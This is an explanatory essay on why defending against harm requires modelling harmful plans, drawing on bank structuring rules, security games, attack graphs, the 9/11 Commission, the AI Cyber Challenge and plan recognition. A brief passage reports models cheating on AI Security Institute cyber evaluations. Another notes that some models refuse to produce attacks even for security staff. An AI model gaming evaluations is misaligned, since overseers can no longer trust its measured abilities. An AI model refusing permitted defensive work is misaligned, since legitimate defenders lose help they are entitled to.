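# Why defending against harm requires an AI to model harmful plans

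## What it means for an AI to model a harmful plan

People who defend against harm usually think about how it would come about. A security guard considers where a thief would try to get in, and a pharmacist checks how the drugs in a prescription could hurt the patient. AI systems now do some of this work, such as screening payments, looking for weaknesses in software and testing other AI systems before release. The knowledge that lets a system foresee an attack could also help someone carry it out, so developers have a reason to keep it out of their models. Leaving it out could also weaken the defence, depending on how much of that knowledge the defence requires.

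A harmful plan is a sequence of steps that would cause serious harm no matter who carried it out. "Modelling" such a plan can mean several things, and a defender may need only some of them.

### Four grades of modelling

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions by one person that total more than $10,000 in a business day. Suppose a bank employee has $27,000 in stolen cash and deposits $9,000 of it on each of three different days so that the bank doesn't file a report. The bank's monitoring software has to detect the pattern across the three deposits.

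US law calls this structuring, and its purpose makes it an offence. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday. Under that guidance, the bank should look further but should not assume that structuring has occurred. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told banks that amounts near the limit do not by themselves require a report of suspicious activity. A bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transactions are designed to evade the limit. Two customers can therefore make the same deposits, and the bank has to distinguish them by what they are planning.

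A system represents a plan when it holds a description that lets it distinguish that plan from others and predict where it leads. For structuring, the description might be that someone splits a sum above the reporting limit into parts below it so that the bank files no report. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the Treasury renewed an order in September 2026 that requires cheque cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in some areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Software that represented the plan with the limit as a variable would catch a run of $950 payments there, which software that stored only "several payments just under $10,000" would miss.

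Modeling a harmful plan is a separate ability from predicting its next step. A 1988 ruling, reprinted in the FDIC's *Appendix A to Part 103*, concerns a teller who notices the same person coming in each day to buy cashier's cheques with between $9,000 and $9,900 in cash. A very simple program could predict the next day's purchase from this habit without modeling what the purchases are for. A bank that has correctly identified the plan, meanwhile, may not know which branch will receive the next deposit, because the legal definition of structuring covers any amount, at any number of institutions, on any number of days.

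Generating a plan means constructing, by search or reasoning, a plan that would work and that nobody supplied. The monitoring software would do this if it took the bank's own detection rules and searched for a schedule of transfers that triggered none of them. Computer scientists who build software agents have long distinguished generating a plan from selecting one. Many agents select from a fixed library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Meneguzzi and Luck observed that such agents rely on the designer to foresee every relevant situation. Their interpreter, AgentSpeak(PL), adds a planner that searches through possible states of the world and puts the new plans it finds into the library.

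Adopting a plan means taking it as a guide to one's own actions. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that the plans people settle on guide their later conduct in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. He also noticed that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure or a state of mind, and the computer scientist Martha Pollack defined the second sense in *A Model of Plan Inference*. On her account, an agent has a plan when it holds three beliefs and three intentions. It believes that it can perform each act in the plan, that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a part. It intends to perform each act, to perform them as a way of reaching the goal, and for each to play its part.

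An observer who infers someone's plan attributes all six beliefs and intentions to that person but need not share any of them. In one of Pollack's examples, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to restrict the file to faculty members. The observer sees what the user is attempting and that it will fail because Tom is the system manager, and file permissions do not apply to him. Similarly, the employee might deposit $9,000 at each of three branches on one day, believing that every branch counts separately. The scheme fails because the bank adds the deposits together and files its report. The bank still wants to know what the employee was trying to do, and software that could represent only successful plans would not help it find out.

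On Pollack's analysis, software that attributes a structuring plan to an employee has not adopted that plan itself. Whether representing a plan is this distinct from adopting it inside a trained neural network is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

### Three ways of lacking harmful plans

An AI "without harmful plans" could be any of three different systems. The first can't represent such plans, so it treats the employee's transfers as just three deposits. The second represents them well but refuses to work with them, so it declines when a compliance officer asks how staff could get money past the current rules. The third answers the compliance officer in full but never chooses such a plan as its own.

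An AI lacks knowledge of harmful plans only if it is unable to model them. An AI that refuses to share this knowledge withholds it from the compliance officer as well as the thief, unless it can tell them apart. If an AI's only restriction is that it never adopts harmful plans, the defender loses no help, though the AI may also help a thief who passes for a compliance officer.

Which of these a developer gets depends largely on how it trains the model. A large language model produces text using a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The software company Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across massive amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts the values to improve its predictions. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage,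 including whatever the text contains about fraud. In post-training, developers steer the model's behaviour more directly by giving it tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds.

Developers who want a model that cannot represent some kind of harm therefore tend to start with the pretraining text, while refusal and good conduct come mostly from post-training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a "constitution" that sets out the values it wants them to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document to create training data and rank responses, and that the document includes fixed prohibitions, such as one on assistance with bioweapons. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it expects the model to draw on human concepts by default, because of the human text in its training. Post-training of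 this kind shapes, imperfectly, what a model does with concepts it already has. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s new constitution*, the post that announced the document, that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

Post-training can shape what a model knows as well as how it behaves. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, describes gains in ability as coming increasingly from post-training. A developer who filtered only the pretraining text would therefore not control everything the model learns.

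### The argument that a defender needs harmful plans

The argument that defence requires modelling harmful plans has four premises. An adversary here means an agent who chooses actions to defeat the defender.

1. A defender chooses between protective measures by comparing the outcomes it expects from each.
2. Those outcomes depend on what an adversary would do, or how a failure would unfold, with the measure in place.
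3. To estimate that, someone needs a description of what the adversary would do or how the failure would unfold.
4. The defender has to hold that description itself.

The defender must therefore represent harmful plans. Suppose the bank can total each person's cash either daily or weekly, but not both. The daily total misses an employee who spreads $27,000 over three days. The weekly total catches him, unless he learns of it and spreads the money over three weeks. A manager can't judge how useful either check is without considering what the employee would do next.

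Each of the usual objections is to a different premise. Premise 1 is false for a defender that learns from losses, because it keeps whichever measure has lost the least money so far and forms no expectation about the thief. Premise 2 is false if the defender can prove a limit that holds whatever anyone does. For example, if the bank reported every cash payment, however small, the employee would gain nothing by splitting a sum, and nobody would have to work out how he might split it.

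Software that watches for departures from normal contradicts premise 3, because it needs a description of ordinary behaviour but not of theft. But it may flag honest customers whose behaviour happens to look odd. Banks already spend time and money on flags raised without evidence of a plan. In *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that a Treasury under secretary called the time and money spent on reports of suspected structuring by legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

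Premise 4 fails if another system does the modelling. A general assistant with no model of structuring could work beside a specialised detector that has one. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. No single layer in such an arrangement has to contain all the relevant knowledge. However, this reply is a larger concession than the others, because it shows that a particular model can do without harmful plans only while some other model or person still models them.

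The reply from losses faces a mathematical difficulty. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent can become competent at many tasks without learning how its environment works. The term "world model" is loose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and covers anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues used it narrowly, for an estimate of the probability $P$ that the environment moves from one given state to another after a given action. Their agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. They proved that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover each $P$ with an error no larger than

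$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. If it starts with action $a$, it succeeds if a certain transition occurs at most $k$ times in a series of trials. If it starts with action $b$, it succeeds if the transition occurs more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the action that is more likely to succeed. Raising $k$ until the agent switches from $b$ to $a$ therefore reveals the transition's approximate probability. The agent could not make these choices competently unless it had, in some form, acquired that information.

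A defender that at first learned only from losses, and became good at a wide range of multi-step goals, would therefore contain a model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone intended it to. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model of this kind can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective. A system that knows how each transfer changes the bank's records therefore has, in principle, what it needs to work out structuring, even if nobody has ever described it to the system.

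The theorem has two limits that matter for defence. First, Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model, so the theorem may not apply to a program that only approves or blocks one payment at a time. Second, the guarantee is weak for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula allows an error of about 0.07 on a transition with probability one half, which is tolerable, but about 0.005 on a transition with probability 0.001, which is five times the probability itself. Attacks are often rare, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard while knowing very little about them.

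The original proof also assumed that the agent never randomises and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions, though the reconstruction is less accurate when the agent randomises. Both papers still assume that the probabilities stay fixed over time, and an employee who changes his method when the bank changes its rules may not satisfy that assumption. The theorem therefore makes premise 3 more credible for capable, far-sighted systems, but it does not establish that every defender represents its adversaries' plans.

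### A strong and a weak version

The claim that defence requires modelling has a weak version, that a defender must represent harmful plans, and a strong version, that it must be able to generate them. The four premises support only the weak version, because premise 3 requires a description, which someone else could have written.

An AI can recognise and counter a harmful plan using a description its programmers supplied, without having to invent the plan. *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling* (Rao and Murray, 1994) describes an early air-combat simulation in which the programmers gave simulated pilots a library of manoeuvres, with some plans for carrying out a manoeuvre and others for recognising it in an opponent. In the paper's example, a blue pilot watches two red aircraft. If one swings out to the left and the other to the right, the blue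 pilot concludes that they are attempting a pincer attack and responds with a different manoeuvre that keeps both blue aircraft together.

Rao and Murray assumed that the observer has correct and complete knowledge of the plans it is trying to recognise, and noted that incomplete knowledge makes recognition incomplete. This assumption can fail in bank fraud. A customer may split the money before it reaches the bank, for instance by buying small money orders elsewhere, so that the bank sees only what FFIEC calls the aftermath, such as consecutively numbered orders in the same handwriting. A plan library that described only split cash deposits would miss this. Someone could add the missing entry after a case is discovered, but an adversary who keeps inventing methods will stay ahead of a library that grows only after each loss. The strong version is most plausible against such adversaries and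 least plausible where the same few schemes recur.

If detectors fail when they have no description of fraud, that is evidence for the weak version but leaves the strong one open. Supporting the strong version would require showing that a defender given every known plan still does worse than one that can construct new plans.

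## Anticipating an attacker by working out the attacker's best move

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives the clearest case for a defender that generates harmful plans. The defender picks a defence $d$, the attacker picks an attack $a$, and the defender loses an amount $L(d,a)$. A cautious defender assumes that the attacker will do as much damage as he can, and picks the defence that keeps this damage lowest:

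$$\min_d \max_a L(d,a).$$

Game theorists call this a minimax choice. The inner part, $\max_a L(d,a)$, is the damage from the best attack against a particular defence. Unless the defender can prove a limit on the damage from all attacks at once, it has to find the best attack to know the damage, and it has to repeat the search for each defence it considers.

### Two sites and one guard

Suppose a company keeps goods worth 10 at site 1 and goods worth 100 at site 2. It can afford one guard, who prevents both accidents and thefts at the site where he is posted. Without a guard, site 1 has a 0.5 chance of an accident that destroys everything there, and site 2 has a 0.01 chance.

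A company that considers only accidents puts the guard at site 1, because the expected loss from accidents is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if site 1 is unguarded and 0.01 × 100 = 1 if site 2 is. A thief who sees the guard at site 1 goes to site 2 and takes 100. If the company considers the thief, it guards site 2 instead, and he takes 10 from site 1.

The company can do slightly better by choosing the guard's site at random. Suppose it guards site 2 with probability $p$, and the thief knows $p$ but not where the guard is today. If he goes to site 1, the company loses $10p$ on average, because he succeeds only when the guard is at site 2. If he goes to site 2, it loses $100(1-p)$. Raising $p$ increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at $p = 10/11$, where the company loses about 9.1 on average from either attack. If the thief could see the guard,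 the same random schedule would lose about 18.2 on average, and the company would do better to keep the guard at site 2.

Preparing for a thief is wasteful if there isn't one, since guarding site 2 means losing 4 more to accidents on average. If the chance of a theft is $q$ and the two kinds of loss add up, the expected loss is $1 + 100q$ when guarding site 1 and $5 + 10q$ when guarding site 2. Guarding site 2 is better when $q$ is above about 4.4%.

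The company in this example had to represent two harmful plans but hardly had to generate anything. Someone had already listed the sites, and the company only compared two numbers.

### Patrols and attack graphs

Milind Tambe's research group applied the same reasoning to security patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the group's account of its work, describes ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 because its police couldn't watch every terminal at once. ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a schedule of patrol combinations and the attacker responds by choosing a terminal. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the program randomised the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside it. The US air marshals and the Coast Guard later adopted similar schedulers.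 *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) also lists ticket inspections on the Los Angeles metro and a system called PAWS, which protects wildlife in Uganda from poachers. These games assume the worst case, in which the attacker already knows everything about the patrol.

It is hard to tell how well ARMOR worked, because attacks on airports are rare and nobody could count the ones it prevented. *AI for Social Impact* reports that police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they began using ARMOR, and that they went on using it for ten years. The seizures are weak evidence about terrorism, since most people carrying drugs through an airport are not planning an attack. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which defenders did better when their models allowed for attackers who reason imperfectly. A real attacker may not make his best move, and a defender who can predict his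 mistakes can exploit them. Predicting them requires a more detailed model of the attacker than minimax does.

In ARMOR, as in the two-site example, people supply the list of possible attacks. With an attack graph, software can instead assemble attacks from smaller steps. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) describes a graph in which each point is a state of a computer network, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each arrow is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph. Ten stages with three options at each give only 30 steps but 59,049 paths, far more than anyone would list by hand.

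In one model, the defender divides a budget among the steps of a possible attack. If the defender spends $d$ on a step, the attacker pays $d/w$ to take it, where $w$ is the step's "attack surface", a measure of how hard the step is to defend. Suppose an attacker can enter a company's network through its website, with an attack surface of 3, or its email server, with an attack surface of 1. Both lead to a single link into the customer database, with an attack surface of 2. If the company has a budget of 12 and spends 9 on the website and 3 on the email server, either route costs the attacker 3. If it spends all 12 on the link, either route costs the attacker 6.

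When only one target is worth attacking, the best defence is to spend the whole budget on a set of steps that every path to the target must cross. The defender chooses the set with the smallest total attack surface and divides the budget in proportion to each step's attack surface. If that total is $Z$ and the budget is $B$, every path costs the attacker at least $B/Z$. When the web server is also valuable to the attacker, the company has to protect both it and the database. In an example from Barth and colleagues, splitting the budget evenly between the two holds the attacker's return to 1 for each unit he spends. Spending it all on the web server raises that return to 5, and spending it all on the database lets him attack the web server at no cost.

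A program can apply the rule for a single target without listing the attacker's paths, but it still has to model every step in them, including how hard each one is to defend and where it leads. A standard route-finding program can use the same information to find the attacker's easiest path. A system that can allocate the budget well therefore has nearly everything it needs to generate the attack. It will also leave a route undefended if the route's steps are missing from its graph.

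### Making imagination a routine

Several US officials had thought of the method used in the attacks of 11 September 2001, but nobody had analysed it in depth. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, gives examples. In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on terrorism, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The military command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

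In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things Osama bin Laden's organisation might attempt. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. In terms of the game, the analysts had the plan $a$ on their list but maximised the wrong quantity because they misjudged what the attacker wanted.

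The 9/11 Commission concluded that the government should find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". US intelligence agencies had developed methods for this after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the Commission found that nearly all of them shared four steps. Analysts first think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. They then identify signs that would precede the most dangerous attacks, collect intelligence on those signs where they can, and set up defences that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning.

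Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analyzed, from the enemy's point of view, how terrorists might attack using aircraft. The 9/11 Commission believed that analysts who did this would soon have noticed that the terrorists needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet, which no terrorist group had managed to find before. Flight training would then have become a sign worth watching for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Neither event affected the government's warnings.

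The Commission acknowledged that all of this is easier to see in hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when the government was receiving at least tens of thousands of threat reports. This is a weaker objection to working out a plan in detail than to simply adding another plan to a list, because the detail shows which few reports deserve attention. Nobody can know how well the method would have worked, since the Commission found that the agencies had not really tried it on al-Qaeda.

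### Finding and repairing flaws in software

Software allows a firmer test, because anyone can run a suspected attack to see whether it works, then run it again to see whether a repair stops it. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its health counterpart ARPA-H held the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The contest used real open-source software and gave teams access to large language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture.

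*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on the contest, examines the code and results of the seven finalists. In the final in August 2025, the systems ran for about 143 hours on software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned up to 2 points for a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program misbehave, for instance by crashing. It earned up to 6 points for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working.

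The systems found flaws in two main ways. The first, fuzzing, runs a program repeatedly on automatically varied inputs until something breaks. Because it needs only a way to detect misbehaviour, it generates working attacks with almost no representation of what is wrong with the program. In the second, a language model reads the code, picks out suspicious places and writes an input that would trigger the flaw. Most teams combined the two. Language models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers, and the fuzzers varied the models' failed attempts to search for one that worked.

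Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone for comparison, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C software but only 4 of the 23 in Java software, partly because the Java inputs had to satisfy stricter rules about their content. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. In 15 of these cases, the system had information on which lines of code had recently changed and could concentrate on them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models, which could work out what format an input needed or what conditions it had to meet. Four teams gave their models general guidance, written by people, about known classes of flaw, but the models had to construct the particular attack themselves.

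Zhang and colleagues give the scores below, along with the accuracy of each team's repairs. The last column shows which teams also tried to repair suspected flaws that their systems had not managed to trigger.

| Team | Final score | Repairs submitted | Correct repairs | Tried repairs without a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | No |
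| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | Yes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | Yes |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | No |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | Yes |

The final scores are a poor guide to which method works best, because most of the gap between teams came from systems breaking down. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the third and fourth of seven phases, and Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered.

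The three teams that tried repairs without a demonstrated attack were also the three least accurate. However, the accuracy figures cover all of a team's repairs, including those based on working attacks, so they don't isolate the accuracy of repairs made without one. Zhang and colleagues trace the low accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of invalid repairs on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated many repairs in parallel without removing duplicates. Lacrosse submitted too few repairs to judge.

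The more direct evidence is thin and mixed. Teams could earn extra points by linking a repair to the evidence for the flaw. Of the links to a working attack alone, 79 of 85 were correct, compared with 1 of 3 links to a code-scanning tool's warning alone. But a defender that recognises a familiar mistake can sometimes fix it without working out how anyone would exploit it. Three systems correctly repaired flaws in one program without ever triggering them. The same mistake occurred five times in one large function, and some of the systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance together. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also lists 11 repairs to flaws that the organisers had not planted, 3 of them made without a demonstrated attack.

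A demonstrated attack doesn't guarantee a good repair either. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI repair programs, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, a working attack for each planted flaw. They produced 110 repairs that passed every automatic test, but experts who read the repairs found that 46 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others blocked the route the attack had used but left the flaw open to a different one. A repair of that second kind lowers $L(d,a)$ for one attack, but the attacker's best remaining attack may be nearly as damaging as before.

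The more accurate finalists tended to check repairs against several attacks, run more fuzzing on the repaired program or have a language model criticise the result. Even so, between 16% and 21% of the repairs from the two highest-scoring teams were wrong. This gives some support to the strong version of the claim for repairing software, because a defender with one known attack often stops only that attack, and has to try others to discover this. A model that refuses to produce those other attacks, as some do even for security staff, leaves this testing to other tools.

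Teams got better at both finding and repairing software flaws during the contest. In the semifinal they found 22 planted flaws and repaired 15 of them, or 68% (DARPA, 2024). In the final they found 54 and repaired 43, or 80%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The programme's manager, Andrew Carney, said there was evidence that finding a flaw may help a system repair it where other methods of writing code struggle. The two rounds are only roughly comparable, because the organisers changed both the software and the rules. The final tested each repair against the attacks that all the teams had found, whereas in the semifinal a team had to supply its own working attack. The semifinal rule held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them, which suggests that the two abilities are partly separate.

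Reports from 2026 cover finding flaws much more than repairing them. Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of unknown flaws, some of them decades old. It then gave selected technology vendors access to the model to find and fix flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The finalists from the AI Cyber Challenge kept working for prize money and had found 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

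The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber task that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A few months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted. The trend covers AISI's set of cyber tasks as a whole, with no separate figure for repairs. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, so such scores need some caution.

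The most useful evidence on repair comes from a pilot across nine UK government organisations. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's first-hand account of the pilot, describes how teams used frontier models to scan the government's public code. In a month the teams identified 407 weaknesses, some of them already known, at a cost of £13,000 in model usage. One team had its models combine separate weaknesses into longer attack paths, much as an attack graph does. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses, but the Centre warned that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because the models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. It said AI "shows promise" for repairs too, provided that review and prioritisation can keep up. AISI reached a similar view after using models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, where methods that took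 more human work gave more conclusive results.

These reports show that finding flaws became faster and cheaper in 2026, but not that repair improved at the same rate. In the government pilot, people had become the limiting factor.

### Learning from losses instead

The simplest way to learn from losses is to choose whichever protection would have lost least so far, but an attacker who knows this rule can beat it. In the two-site example, the company starts with its guard at site 1, so the thief takes 100 from site 2. The guard moves to site 2, and the thief takes 10 from site 1 on each of the next ten days. Losses from the two sites are now equal, so the guard moves back, and the thief returns to site 2. The company loses 200 every eleven days, or 18.2 a day, twice what it would have lost by leaving the guard at either site permanently. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with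 Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks with the same effect on a defender that relies only on how often past attacks occurred. That defender's excess losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A better rule keeps some randomness. The company gives each option a weight, picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, and after each day reduces each weight according to what that option would have lost. Suppose the weights start equal and a loss of 100 halves an option's weight. A thief who always makes his best move goes to site 2 for the first four days, and the company's expected losses are 50, 33, 20 and 11. By the fifth day, without knowing who the thief is or what he wants, the company guards site 2 with probability 16/17, close to the 10/11 that minimax recommends.

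The general result concerns regret, which is the defender's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed defence chosen with hindsight, where that defence may itself be a random mix. With $N$ options, losses between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds, Barth and colleagues use a bound of

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}} + \frac{\ln N}{T}.$$

The bound holds for every sequence of attacks, including one chosen by someone who knows the defender's method. Algorithms with this property are called "no-regret" because the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In the two-site example, the best fixed mix loses at most 9.1 a day on average, whatever the thief does, so the learner's average loss exceeds the planner's guaranteed 9.1 by at most the bound. With losses scaled up to 100, the bound is about 6.6 a day after 100 days and 0.6 a day after 10,000.

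Barth and colleagues extended the method to a defender that starts with no knowledge of the network and discovers each step in the attack graph only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, the defender moves some of its budget towards the steps on the attacker's path. They proved that attackers' average profit against this defender approaches their average profit against the best fixed defence, even one designed with complete knowledge of the network.

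Learning can also beat planning when the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a network has 20 equally exposed machines, only one of which is worth attacking. If the planner doesn't know which one, it has to spread its budget evenly, and the attacker's return is 20 times what it would be against a defence concentrated on the right machine. A learner sees where the attacks go and moves its budget there. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) likewise lists as an advantage of this kind of learning that it works when the defender doesn't know the adversary's incentives.

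Some methods combine learning with a partial model of the opponent. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) considers a defender that faces a different attacker each day, drawn from $k$ known types, and knows how each type would respond to any schedule. The defender's regret is at most $2\sqrt{k/T}$, however many targets there are. The defender has to represent what each type would do, even though it doesn't need to know which type is coming.

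The no-regret result is a serious objection to the premise that a defender must compare the outcomes it expects, since the learner does nearly as well in the long run without comparing them. But the learner must first suffer the losses it learns from. In the example, the company expects to lose about 114 over the first four days, compared with about 36 if it had worked out the minimax schedule beforehand. A better learning rule can't remove this disadvantage entirely, because Barth and colleagues give a small network in which the best planned defence does slightly better than every possible learner.

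The method also depends on conditions that many defenders don't meet. The defender has to see each attack clearly enough to know how much it would have lost under its other options, and it has to be able to move its budget without penalty. Most importantly, it has to survive each attack. Barth and colleagues say their approach suits thefts of credit card numbers, which a business can absorb, but not catastrophic attacks, where there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. If the company couldn't survive losing the goods at site 2, a rule that starts by guarding each site half the time would give a well-informed thief an even chance of bankrupting it on the first day.

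A defender can learn with less harm by training on simulated attacks. Shellphish's system in the AI Cyber Challenge, for instance, ran five minutes of fuzzing on each repaired program before submitting the repair, so that a bad repair could fail harmlessly. A learner trained this way needs no model of the attacker, but some other part of the system has to generate the attacks.

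## Recognising a harmful plan from partial evidence: fraud detection

Patrol schedules and attack graphs prepare a defender for attacks that have not started. A bank's fraud team usually starts later, with a few transactions that may be part of a harmful plan, and has to decide whether they are while it can still stop the rest. Computer scientists call this plan recognition, which means inferring what someone is trying to do from some of their actions.

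### Comparing plans with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Let $O$ be the actions that the bank has observed, and $G$ a plan or goal that might explain them. Then

$$P(G \mid O) \propto P(O \mid G)\,P(G).$$

The prior, $P(G)$, is the probability of the plan before the bank sees the evidence. The likelihood, $P(O \mid G)$, is the chance that someone with that plan would take the observed actions. The bank multiplies the two for each plan on its list, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

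Suppose a million customers deposit cash and 1,000 of them are structuring their deposits to avoid a report. (All figures here are invented.) One in five structurers deposits $9,000 on three consecutive days, as does one in 1,000 of the other customers. The pattern therefore fits 200 structurers and 999 other people, so a customer who fits it has about a 17% chance of being a structurer. The pattern is 200 times as common among structurers, but structurers are so rare that an innocent explanation is still more likely. Now suppose half of the 200 structurers used a different branch each day, compared with one in 20 of the 999 others. That leaves 100 structurers and about 50 other people, so the probability rises to 67%.

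Bayes' rule can only compare plans that are on the list. Leaving a plan off gives it a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise its probability after that. Suppose the employee with $27,000 in stolen cash pays six acquaintances to deposit $4,500 each in their own accounts and transfer it to him. If the bank's list contains only "one person is splitting deposits" and "ordinary business", the software has to divide all the probability between those two. It may assign near certainty to "ordinary business", even if both explanations fit the evidence badly.

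The bank could add "something else" to the list and give it a small prior. But it would also need the likelihood of these transactions under "something else", which it can't calculate for a plan that nobody has described. It could instead spread the likelihood thinly over every possible pattern of transactions. "Something else" would then become the most probable explanation only when the transactions are very improbable under every explanation on the list, including ordinary business. The bank would learn that its explanations fit badly, but not what the customer was trying to do or what he would do next.

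### Recognising a goal by planning for it

Early work on plan recognition mostly relied on lists of plans written by hand. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) replaced these with a list of possible goals and a description of the available actions, which a planner uses to search for plans. The bank would have to list the goal "deposit the cash without a report" but not every way of achieving it.

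For each goal, the program runs the planner twice. One run finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cost $c(G,\bar{O})$ of the cheapest plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner assume that people tend to choose cheap plans, which gives the likelihood

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})]}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for cheap plans. If the observed actions would be a costly detour for someone with goal $G$, they are poor evidence for $G$.

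Suppose a customer has deposited $9,000 on each of three days, and count each visit to the bank as a cost of 1. If his goal is to deposit $27,000 without a report, he needs at least three visits, whether he makes these deposits or others, such as $10,000, $10,000 and $7,000. The cost difference is 0, so the likelihood of the deposits is 0.5. If he simply wanted the money in his account, one visit would have been enough. That gives a cost difference of 2 and, with $\beta = 1$, a likelihood of about 0.12. The probability that he is avoiding a report is therefore 81% if the two goals have equal priors, but 0.4% if only one customer in 1,000 has that goal.

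Ramírez and Geffner gave every goal an equal prior in their experiments. In one experiment, the program had to work out a hacker's goal, such as vandalising a set of servers or stealing information from them. The hacker's full plan averaged about 18 actions. After seeing a tenth of the actions, the program always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for that place. After seeing half, it always ranked the true goal first with no ties.

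The hacker test was much easier than fraud detection. The hacker always took an optimal route and never tried to mislead anyone. Every goal on the list was an attack, so the program had to identify which attack was under way but not whether there was one. The true goal was also always on the list, an assumption that researchers still make. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), for example, includes one correct goal among the candidates. The method therefore gives zero prior probability to unlisted goals instead of unlisted plans. It can recognise a new way of avoiding a report if its description of the available actions covers every step, but it can't recognise a goal that nobody has listed.

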